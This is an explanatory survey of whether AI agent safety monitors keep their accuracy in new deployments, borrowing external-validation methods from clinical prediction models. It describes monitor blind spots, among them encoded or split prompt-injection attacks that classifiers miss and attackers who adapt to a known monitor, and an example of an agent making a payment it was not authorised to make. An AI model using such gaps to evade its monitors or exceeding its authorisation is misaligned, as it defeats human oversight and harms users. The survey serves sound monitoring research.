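# Whether agent safety monitors transfer across tools, users and deployment settings

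## What an agent safety monitor does and what a transfer claim says

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as reading files, sending messages, running commands and making payments. An agent safety monitor is a system that reads the record of what the agent does and flags or blocks unsafe actions. Researchers test a monitor on records that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe, and publish its accuracy on them. A company that adopts the monitor runs it on its own agent, with its own tools, users and rules. The problem of transfer is whether the published accuracy holds in that new setting.

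### From a trace to a verdict

A trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the record of one agent run. It contains the user's messages, the agent's own text, its tool calls and the results. Suppose a user asks an agent to review an invoice. The agent opens the file, finds a vendor and an amount, and uses them in a call to a payment tool. The tool confirms the transfer, and the agent tells the user that the invoice is settled. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, use a case like this to explain why traces are hard to judge. The vendor and amount are right and no single message reads as harmful, but the run is unsafe because the user authorised only a review.

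A monitor takes such a trace and returns a judgment. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about a monitor of the same name, gives the monitor's exact prompt, which contains a definition of "safe" and "unsafe", the full trace between two markers, and an instruction to output only one of those two words. For the invoice trace, the correct output is "unsafe". The paper treats a trace as a series of steps, each an action plus the observation that follows it, and counts the whole trace as unsafe if any step is unsafe. A trace in which the agent reads a malicious instruction on a web page and ignores it counts as safe.

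Other monitors receive different inputs. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, provides the user's instruction, the agent's proposed actions and a picture or text description of the screen, and the monitor must approve or block the actions. The classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives the user's messages and the tool calls but no tool outputs. On the invoice trace, it would receive the request for a review and the payment call but not the invoice.

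A monitor often bases its verdict on a score, which is higher for traces it rates as more likely to be unsafe. It flags every trace that scores above a threshold, which someone has to choose.

### The main kinds of monitor

Content guard models, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, are the oldest kind of monitor. They are language models trained to label a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. *AgentDoG* points out that these models mostly judge the last turn of a conversation, so they can miss a bad payment in the middle of a trace if the closing message is polite.

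A newer group of guard models is trained on whole traces. AgentDoG, for example, generated more than 100,000 synthetic traces with a library of about 10,000 tools, discarded nearly half in quality checks, and fine-tuned small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on the rest.

Training on traces may not be enough. Jiao and Anderson distinguish harmful content, which is visible in the words of a request or an action, from unsafe tool use, which depends on whether the action fits the interaction that led to it. To test unsafe tool use, they compared 180 pairs of traces with identical messages and final actions. The traces in each pair differed only in the description of the called tool, which in the unsafe version no longer explained the tool's inputs properly. In one pair, for example, nothing distinguished the username input from the password input. Three open guard models scored the unsafe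 version higher no more often than chance. On 258 pairs that differed in harmful content, the same guards scored the unsafe version higher more than 70% of the time. The tool-use pairs are a narrow test, since a degraded tool description is quite different from an unauthorised payment, but they isolate a kind of evidence that the guards' outputs did not reflect.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that gets written instructions and a trace from an operator, and it needs no safety training. The *OSGuard* prompt, for example, lists grounds for blocking, including sending data outside the scope of the task and weakening security settings to make progress easier. An operator can easily change the rules by editing the prompt, but doing so produces a different monitor whose accuracy is unknown. Jiao and Anderson left prompted judges out of their comparison partly because the prompt,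 rubric and reasoning budget all affect the result.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds almost no computation, because the monitored model has already computed its activations. They also built a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a prompted language model judges inputs with intermediate scores. With the language model judging about 8% of inputs, the cascade made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. Those probes screen users' prompts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of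 Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies probes to long agent traces. Jiao and Anderson's probe, TACIT, reads the activations of a separate model as that model processes the trace, so it also works on agents whose own activations can't be accessed.

The last kind, the action gate, judges a single proposed action before it runs, and it could use any of the methods above to do so. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a second agent reviews only actions that would leave a restricted work area. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the area and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Gates are now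 common, and Anthropic made its own the default on several plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

### Measuring accuracy

Take 1,000 invented traces, 100 of them unsafe and 900 safe, and a single monitor that gives each a score from 0 to 1. The results at three thresholds look like this:

| Threshold | Unsafe traces flagged (of 100) | Safe traces flagged (of 900) | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Macro-F1 |
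|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 100% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% | 47% | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 450 | 98% | 50% | 18% | 0.48 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of unsafe traces that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe traces that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are unsafe. At a threshold of 0.9, precision is perfect, but the monitor misses 95 of the 100 unsafe traces.

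Real monitors do this too. On TraceSafe, a benchmark of tool-calling traces, Jiao and Anderson measured 100% precision and less than 1% sensitivity for Qwen3Guard. *AgentDoG* reports both extremes on another benchmark, R-Judge. The content guard ShieldGemma had 100% precision and 1% sensitivity, while a small general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, had 100% sensitivity and 53% precision. A monitor that flagged every trace would get about the same result as Llama, because just over half of the R-Judge traces are unsafe.

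F1 tries to catch such cases by combining precision and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with the unsafe traces as the target and one with the safe traces as the target. In the middle row the two scores are 0.59 and 0.94, which gives 0.76. The monitor in the table that misses 95 unsafe traces gets a macro-F1 of 0.52, while the one that misses two gets 0.48, although someone guarding a payment system might well prefer the second. The medical guidance *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) objects to plain F1 because F1 doesn't count the cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged. Macro-F1 does count them, but it still weights the two classes equally, regardless of how much harm a missed attack or a false alarm causes.

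AUC, also called the c-statistic, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe trace scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If we group the invented monitor's scores into the four bands set by the thresholds and count ties as half, its AUC is 0.89 in every row of the table, including the row where it catches almost nothing.

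A monitor is calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match the share of traces that are actually unsafe. This monitor gives scores between 0.5 and 0.9 to 75 unsafe traces and 90 safe ones, so 45% of the traces in that band are unsafe. If it were calibrated, at least 50% would be. It therefore overstates the danger there, even though it ranks traces well. Conversely, a monitor that gives all 1,000 traces a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of them are unsafe, but it cannot distinguish unsafe traces from safe ones.

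### What a transfer claim asserts

A published accuracy figure describes one monitor on one collection. A transfer claim says more: this monitor, with this threshold, will perform this well on those traces. Written out, with A for the collection and B for the new setting, the claim is that

P(score > threshold | unsafe) in B ≈ P(score > threshold | unsafe) in A

and that the same holds for the safe traces. The left side of the first line is the sensitivity in B, and the matching line for safe traces gives the false positive rate. The monitor and the threshold stay fixed while the traces change, and B's own rules decide which traces count as unsafe. Medicine calls a test of this kind external validation.

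Accuracy also depends on whether it is measured per action or per trace. If errors are independent, a gate that wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions will interrupt about 63% of harmless runs that contain 100 reviewed actions.

Many headline figures are not transfer claims, because the threshold isn't fixed. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. The average scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but a company has to choose a mode before it knows which will do better on its own traffic. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets administrators set both the unsafe categories and the sensitivity, so its accuracy is only defined for a particular configuration.

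Transfer claims come in three strengths. The weakest is that the monitor's ranking carries over, meaning that unsafe traces in the new setting still tend to score above safe ones and AUC stays about the same. This is useful to a team that reviews the highest-scoring traces by hand each day, but it is not enough for a monitor that has to block actions by itself.

For that, the threshold has to carry over too, so that the same cut-off gives roughly the same sensitivity and false positive rate. Suppose every score is lower on the new traces but their order is unchanged, and a trace that would have scored 0.9 now scores 0.5. AUC is still 0.89, but the monitor, still set to 0.5, now gives the results in the top row of the table, and its sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 5%. Jiao and Anderson give a real example in which the scores were usable but the cut-off was bad. When they used labelled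 TraceSafe traces to choose a new threshold for Qwen3Guard, its macro-F1 on other traces from that benchmark rose from 0.35 to 0.65, with no change to the model.

The strongest claim is that people in the new setting end up better off with the monitor than with whatever they would otherwise use. Accuracy alone cannot establish this. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 18 more unsafe traces and flags 360 more safe ones, or 20 extra false alarms per extra catch. The lower threshold is better only if a miss does more harm than 20 false alarms, so two companies with identical traces could rightly choose different thresholds. The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. An agent that can try a safer route loses a few seconds, while one that shuts down may lose hours of work.

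A monitor's benefit also depends on timing, since a correct verdict on a finished trace comes too late to stop a payment. Jiao and Anderson replayed, piece by piece, an unsafe trace in which an agent changes the settings of a patient's neural implant without authorisation. TACIT's score was already 0.81 at the patient's opening request, before the agent had acted. A monitor with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have intervened at that point, and would also do so in runs where the agent goes on to refuse the request.

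### What can change between settings

The deployment can differ from the collection in many ways. The invoice agent may have payment or messaging tools that are not in the collection. Its operator may replace the underlying model with one that writes differently and makes different mistakes. The format of the trace can also change. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent traces, converts every trace into one common representation before a guard reads it. This allows a fair comparison between guards but does not show how well they work on another company's logs.

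Users can mean different things by the same instruction. One person who says "Sort out this invoice" may be authorising a payment, while another may want only a check. Firms also have different rules. If one firm lets its agent pay small bills and another requires a signature, the same trace can be safe at the first and unsafe at the second, and a monitor without access to the firm's rules will be wrong at one of them. Some rules require actions as well as forbidding them. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) notes that existing guards mainly check for forbidden actions. An agent could pass such a check without filing a record it was required to file.

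Unsafe cases may make up half of a benchmark but only a tiny fraction of real traffic, and those that occur in real traffic may be harder to spot than the ones researchers wrote for a test.

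## How medicine tests a prediction model in a new setting

Medicine has dealt with the transfer problem for longer. A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and test results, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a disease. Researchers build the model with patient data from one hospital or study, and other hospitals then use it for their own patients. Medical statisticians have developed terms and tests for this step, and many of both also apply to agent monitors.

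### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose health-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their hospital. The AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports a sensitivity of 33% and a false positive rate of 17% at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. In every 1,000 stays, about 70 patients had sepsis. The model flagged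 about 180 patients, and only a little over 20 of those had it. Staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they rechecked a patient at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 checks per case.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered sensitivity below 33%, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUC. Epic's better point was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, which is a claim about benefit over ordinary care. The model flagged about 38 stays for each of those patients.

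Moving to a new hospital doesn't explain all of the drop in AUC. Epic labelled its development cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that this trains a model to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Their result therefore combines the effects of a new hospital, a new label and an earlier deadline, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed. A test of an agent monitor can have the same flaw. Detecting an unauthorised payment from a whole trace, including the user's complaint about it, is easier than detecting it before the payment is made.

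The model's accuracy varied between hospitals, so neither Michigan's 0.63 nor Epic's figures can be taken as its accuracy everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several external validations. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

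Epic has since replaced the model with a second version that hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version ranked patients well at all four sites, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold. Some of that difference may come from the fine-tuning, since each site was in effect running its own model. The study can't show how the new version would have done without fine-tuning.

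The detection rate also depended on what was counted, as it does for agent monitors. At Michigan's threshold, the model flagged 60% of the visits with sepsis, but only 25% of the individual scores from the four hours before onset exceeded the threshold.

### Kinds of validation

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard terms. Internal validation tests a model on the same patient population it was developed on, for example by holding back a random part of the data. This reveals overfitting, where a model has learned quirks of its training cases. External validation uses new patients. It is called temporal if they come from the same place at a different time, and geographic if they come from somewhere else. It can also test a model in a different kind of care, or test a model developed on adults on children.

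Suppose a company has built a monitor for the invoice agent. Testing it on a held-out random tenth of the company's labelled traces is internal validation. Testing it on next month's traces from the same agent is temporal validation, and testing it on another company's traces corresponds to geographic validation. The term "validation" can mislead machine-learning readers, who usually use a "validation set" to tune a model and would call the data medicine uses for validation a test set.

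These terms describe where the data came from, and a second pair describes what a test can show. Reproducibility means that a model stays accurate on new cases from the same population, and transportability that it stays accurate in a different but related one. External validation does not always test transportability. If a hospital across town treats the same kinds of patients in the same way, a good result there mostly shows reproducibility.

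Medical papers are often unclear about what kind of transfer or goal their validation tests. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) reviews 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to contain an external validation. About 56% stated the kind of transfer or goal specifically, and 26% described it only vaguely. The other 19% had not run an external validation and only discussed one as future work.

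### Measuring how different the new cases are

*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) replaces the vague word "external" with a measurement of how closely the development and validation samples are related. The next two steps are to measure the model's performance on the validation sample and to interpret that performance in light of the relatedness.

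Their example is a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. It adds up weights for seven patient characteristics and the result of D-dimer, a blood test:

L = −5.02 + 0.71 (male) + 0.67 (no leg injury) + 1.15 (calf swelling of at least 3 cm) + 2.43 (abnormal D-dimer) + four other terms

The probability of a clot is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). A man with no leg injury, a swollen calf, an abnormal D-dimer and none of the other four characteristics has L = −0.06, which gives a probability of 49%. If his D-dimer were normal, the probability would be 8%.

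For the first step, Debray and colleagues fit a second model, the membership model, to predict which sample a patient came from. Its inputs include at least the original model's predictors and the outcome, here whether the patient had a clot. Its c-statistic measures how different the samples are on these variables, from 0.5, when the model can't distinguish them and they are closely related, to 1, when it always can.

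They tested the thrombosis model on three further samples:

| Sample | Patients | Had a clot | Membership c-statistic | Thrombosis model's AUC | Calibration-in-the-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development (primary care) | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 | 0 |
| Primary care A | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| Primary care B | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

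The last column shows how far off the predicted risks are on average, on the log-odds scale. A negative value means the predicted risks are too high. In primary care A, a predicted risk of 22% corresponded to a real risk of about 14%. In secondary care, where specialists see the patients, the same prediction corresponded to a real risk of about 35%.

The membership model barely distinguished primary care A from the development sample, so the AUC of 0.76 there is evidence of reproducibility. The other two samples were clearly different and the AUC rose, which is evidence that the prediction model's ranking of patients transports to them. The AUC rose partly because the predicted risks were more spread out in those samples, and patients who differ more are easier to rank.

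The calibration column shows that a threshold may not work in a new sample even when the AUC is high or the membership c-statistic is low. The predicted risks had the largest average error in the sample with the best AUC. They were also far off in primary care A, where the membership model found almost no difference.

The membership result and the performance result can combine in four ways:

- **Similar cases, good performance.** The model is reproducible. The test says little about settings that differ more.
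- **Similar cases, poor performance.** Something is wrong that the case mix doesn't explain. The model may have overfitted its development data, or the samples may differ in something that the membership model left out.
- **Different cases, good performance.** This is the result a buyer should look for. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, which applies the method to patients with brain haemorrhage, reads it as good discrimination in spite of large differences between groups.
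- **Different cases, poor performance.** The model does not transport to that setting as it stands. Either the relationships it learned don't hold there, or the new cases are harder to tell apart.

An agent monitor needs a modified membership model. The thrombosis model has eight inputs, while a monitor's input may run to thousands of words. A membership model given the full text could probably separate two companies' traces by their tool names or date formats alone. Its c-statistic would be close to 1 for almost any pair of collections, whether or not the difference affected the monitor. A more useful version would use only a short list of features, such as the number of steps, the kinds of tool, the type of risk, the monitor's score and the safe or unsafe label.

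The method also needs the individual development cases, which a vendor may not want to release. Debray and colleagues suggest that developers at least report the mean and standard deviation of L. If a monitor produces scores, its vendor could report their mean and standard deviation without publishing any traces, and a customer could then compare these with the scores on its own traffic.

Wang and Lee (2015), in *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation*, propose an alternative that combines the first two steps. They shuffle cases between the two samples many times, rebuild the model after each shuffle, and check how often the shuffled AUC falls below the real external one. A genetic signature for breast cancer relapse had an AUC of 0.694 in its original data and 0.534 in a second dataset. All 100,000 shuffles gave an AUC above 0.534, so chance was a very poor explanation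 for the drop. Rebuilding a model 100,000 times is feasible for a small regression but not for a guard model with billions of parameters, so the membership model is more practical for monitors.

### Why no model is ever "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model validated, even after several good external results, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

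Patients can differ between settings. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model tested had a higher AUC at the cancer centres. Patients can also be more alike in one place than another. For 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for the more uniform patients in the external data removed about a third of that fall.

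Testing on a random held-out set can't expose a shortcut that also works in that set. Researchers trained a neural network to detect hip fractures in X-rays, and its AUC on a random held-out set was 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when they compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, pain and other patient details, and to 0.52 when they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the network's apparent skill had come from how the hospital handled the patients. Similarly, if the unsafe traces in a benchmark came from a different generator than the safe ones, a monitor could learn to recognise the generator.

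Labels vary as well. When seven expert radiologists judged 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52.

A model can become less accurate over time even if it stays in the same setting. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery, and researchers compared its predictions with outcomes in more than 317,000 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, the predicted rate had risen to 7.6% and the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem. Conditions can also change suddenly. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 admission, after nurses reported too many alerts.

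Van Calster and colleagues conclude that one external validation shows how a model performs in only one place and period. They also reject the common habit of declaring a model valid because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. Even good results in dozens of places would not guarantee good results in the next. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) agree in *From bedside to bench* and want validation repeated as populations and care change.

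Taken literally, the argument would count against any empirical claim about the future. In practice, it is a reason to report how much performance varies, where and when it was measured, and what has changed since. Still, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that each good result in a different setting makes success in an untested one more likely.

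The main advice is to start from the intended use. The validation data should represent the population and setting where someone plans to use the model, but most studies use whatever data are convenient. UK Biobank, a popular health database, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a good result there doesn't show how well a model works for younger or older people. The data must also be limited to what is available when the model is used. A model that predicts deaths from surgery before the operation can't use measurements taken during it. Similarly, a test of an action gate should give it only the part of the trace that exists before the action.

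Van Calster and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer class. A benchmark in which half the traces are unsafe can meet this with 200 to 400 traces. If one real trace in 1,000 is unsafe, a company would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen traces to find 100 unsafe ones.

### From hospitals to agents

| Medicine | Agent monitoring | Why a difference matters |
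|---|---|---|
| Patient | Trace | New cases may be more varied, more alike or harder to judge |
| Hospital | Setting, with its own tools, users, rules and agent | Many cases from one place are still evidence about one place |
| Assay or scanner | Trace format and logging | The model may rely on how someone recorded a case |
| Diagnosis | Unsafe label | Two sets of criteria can give the same case different labels |
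| Time of prediction | Point in the trace where the monitor must decide | Later information makes the task easier |
| Treatment after an alert | Block, retry or human review | The response can prevent the event that the model predicted |

A new assay is a loose match for a new trace format, because an assay usually changes one of several inputs, while a trace format can change everything a monitor reads. The labels match even less closely. Further testing can settle whether a patient has a clot in the leg, but whether a payment was unsafe may depend on a rule specific to one company.

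### The limits of the analogy

The most serious objection is that attackers, unlike diseases, adapt to the software used to detect them. A person who wants an agent to leak data may look for a way around its monitor. Medical validation estimates a model's average performance over a population of cases, but an attacker can choose the cases after the monitor is in place. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of one kind of attack and 20% of another. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, its sensitivity is 57.5%. If attackers then use only the second kind, sensitivity falls to 20%, even though neither the monitor nor either kind of attack has changed.

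This objection mostly doesn't apply to the false positive rate, because people with harmless requests have no reason to disguise them. The same is true of sensitivity to an agent's honest mistakes. For deliberate attacks, an ordinary external validation measures performance against people who are not trying to beat this particular monitor, so a buyer should treat the result as optimistic. The validation is still useful, since a monitor that misses ordinary attacks in a new setting is unlikely to catch adaptive ones. But it should also report results separately for each kind of attack and include a test in which people who know about the monitor try to get past it.

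Testing is also difficult because a monitor changes its own data. When a gate blocks an action, the agent may try something else, so the rest of the trace differs from what it would have been without the gate. If a gate catches 90% of unsafe actions and an agent makes five independent unsafe attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 41%. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure could be quite different, but testers can't measure it using finished traces that contain no blocked actions.

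Clinicians' responses to an alert can distort measures of its accuracy. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may also have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of their definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. They describe silent testing, in which the models produce scores that nobody sees, as the ideal. They couldn't test both versions this way because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

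A company can often run a new monitor silently before letting it block anything, and can use the methods of external validation almost unchanged during that period. Once the monitor starts blocking, the company has to measure outcomes over whole runs, including whether any harm occurred and whether the agent finished its task.

The third objection is that one vendor can ship the same monitor to thousands of settings at once. Medical models are also used at many sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. But those hospitals could fine-tune the new version locally, and people do not look for flaws in a sepsis model to exploit. With a shared monitor, an attacker who finds a gap in one deployment can try it in all the others. Failures are then no longer independent, so good average performance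 across settings gives little protection against simultaneous failure in all of them. A vendor can also update a hosted monitor overnight, leaving customers with test results for a version that no longer runs.

Local validation is still necessary under these conditions, because a shared monitor can have a different false positive rate for each customer. With its customers' permission, the vendor could run the same test in hundreds of settings, which developers of medical models could rarely do, and publish the spread of results along with the average. Each result would need a version number and a date.

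## What happens when a whole collection of traces is held out

A company that wants to know how its monitor will perform in a new setting often has no traces from that setting. It must instead test on part of its own labelled data, which may combine several public collections. It can hold out a random tenth for internal validation, but holding out a whole collection comes closer to external validation and usually lowers measured accuracy.

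### Why a random split flatters a monitor

Suppose a generator wrote 1,000 traces, 20 from each of 50 templates. If the company sets aside 100 traces at random for testing, almost all of them will share a template with some of the other 900. Traces from the same template have the same opening sentence and tools but different vendor names, so the monitor can label a test trace correctly by recognising its template. The two sets also have the same authors, labelling rules and log format, while another company's traces may share none of these.

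Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured the effect for prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts, some malicious and some harmless, and trained a small language model to tell them apart. The classifier scored 100% when tested on a random tenth of the training pool, but about 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

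A second test left three kinds of attack out of training: attacks encoded in a format such as base64, attacks split into two pieces for the model to reassemble, and a few attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that a rule labeling every prompt an attack would have scored.

The second test also used new documents and new attack wording, but these made little difference. In a repeat of the experiment, every attack the classifier missed belonged to one of the three withheld kinds. It caught 88% of the split attacks and only 18% of the encoded ones. Neither more training data on the old kinds of attack nor a larger model consistently improved the results.

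Adding just 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test limited to those two kinds of attack and the harmless prompts. Akhi then tested the classifier on harmless instructions in encodings it hadn't seen. It correctly passed 92% of them when trained without the 24 examples, but only 9% when trained with them. Because the training data contained no harmless encoded prompts, the classifier had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack. A company that adds missed attacks to its training data without similar harmless examples could end up with the same problem.

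### Leaving out one collection at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing applies the idea to whole collections:

1. Gather several collections from different sources, with labels that mean the same thing in each.
2. Remove one collection and train the monitor on all the others.
3. Score the removed collection with that monitor, using a threshold fixed in advance.
4. Put the collection back, remove the next one, and train again from scratch.
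5. Once every collection has had its turn, report the result for each one as well as the overall figure.

The usual alternative, cross-validation, randomly divides the pool into, say, five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Both procedures test every item once, but in cross-validation the monitor has nearly always trained on other items from the same source.

Neither procedure tests the monitor a company ships, which has usually been trained on every collection. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a separate monitor in each round, so it measures how well a training method generalizes to an unfamiliar source.

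In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the procedure to 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, injections hidden in emails or tool results, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. The harmless prompts included business emails from Enron. Fomin merged two password datasets, which left 17 datasets to hold out one at a time.

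The monitor was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Its AUC was 0.996 in five-part cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test portions that some datasets provide. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912. The chance that a random attack scored below a random harmless prompt therefore rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8%.

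The size of the drop varied a great deal between datasets. For the six with official test portions, accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Main content | Accuracy with the rest of the dataset in training | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
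| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. The Enron row matters most for false alarms because every Enron email is harmless, which makes every error a false positive. The false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. An office agent would be hard to use if its monitor flagged about one ordinary email in six.

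Fomin repeated the test with probes on three other models. Gemma-3-27B had a gap of 8.0 points in AUC, close to Llama's 8.4, while two smaller Qwen models had gaps of 15.4 and 16.5. All four had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, the usual test, so those scores didn't show which would drop more when a whole collection was held out.

The probes differed most on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool results and the most agent-like of the datasets. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the detection rate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on which layer the probe read and in what form.

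Even two datasets with the same kind of attack could give very different results. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 91% of those in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench.

The overall AUC of 0.912 needs careful interpretation because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. The best threshold did vary between datasets, but ranking within datasets also suffered. AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts.

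### How the source can stand in for the label

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a monitor can often get the label right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, it could learn to label any prompt that looks like an Enron email as harmless. That rule would work perfectly in cross-validation but miss an attack hidden in a business email.

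To see whether the sources were recognisable, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It resembles the membership model from medicine, but has 18 possible answers instead of two. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

That result shows that a shortcut was available, but the probe may not have used it. Fomin therefore looked at what the probe had learned, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool re-expresses a model's activations as a much larger set of features, most of them zero for any given prompt, and each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a probe on these features and, for each feature j, compared its weight w in the full probe with its weight after leaving out each dataset i:

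retention of j = the smallest value, over all i, of (w of j without dataset i) / (w of j with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Without the Enron emails its weight is 1.9, and without Mosscap it is 0.1. Its retention is 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05, so nearly all of its apparent value depended on Mosscap. A feature that keeps about the same weight whichever dataset is left out has a retention near 1.

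Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The cut-off is a judgment call, and on Llama the share of shortcuts ranges from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

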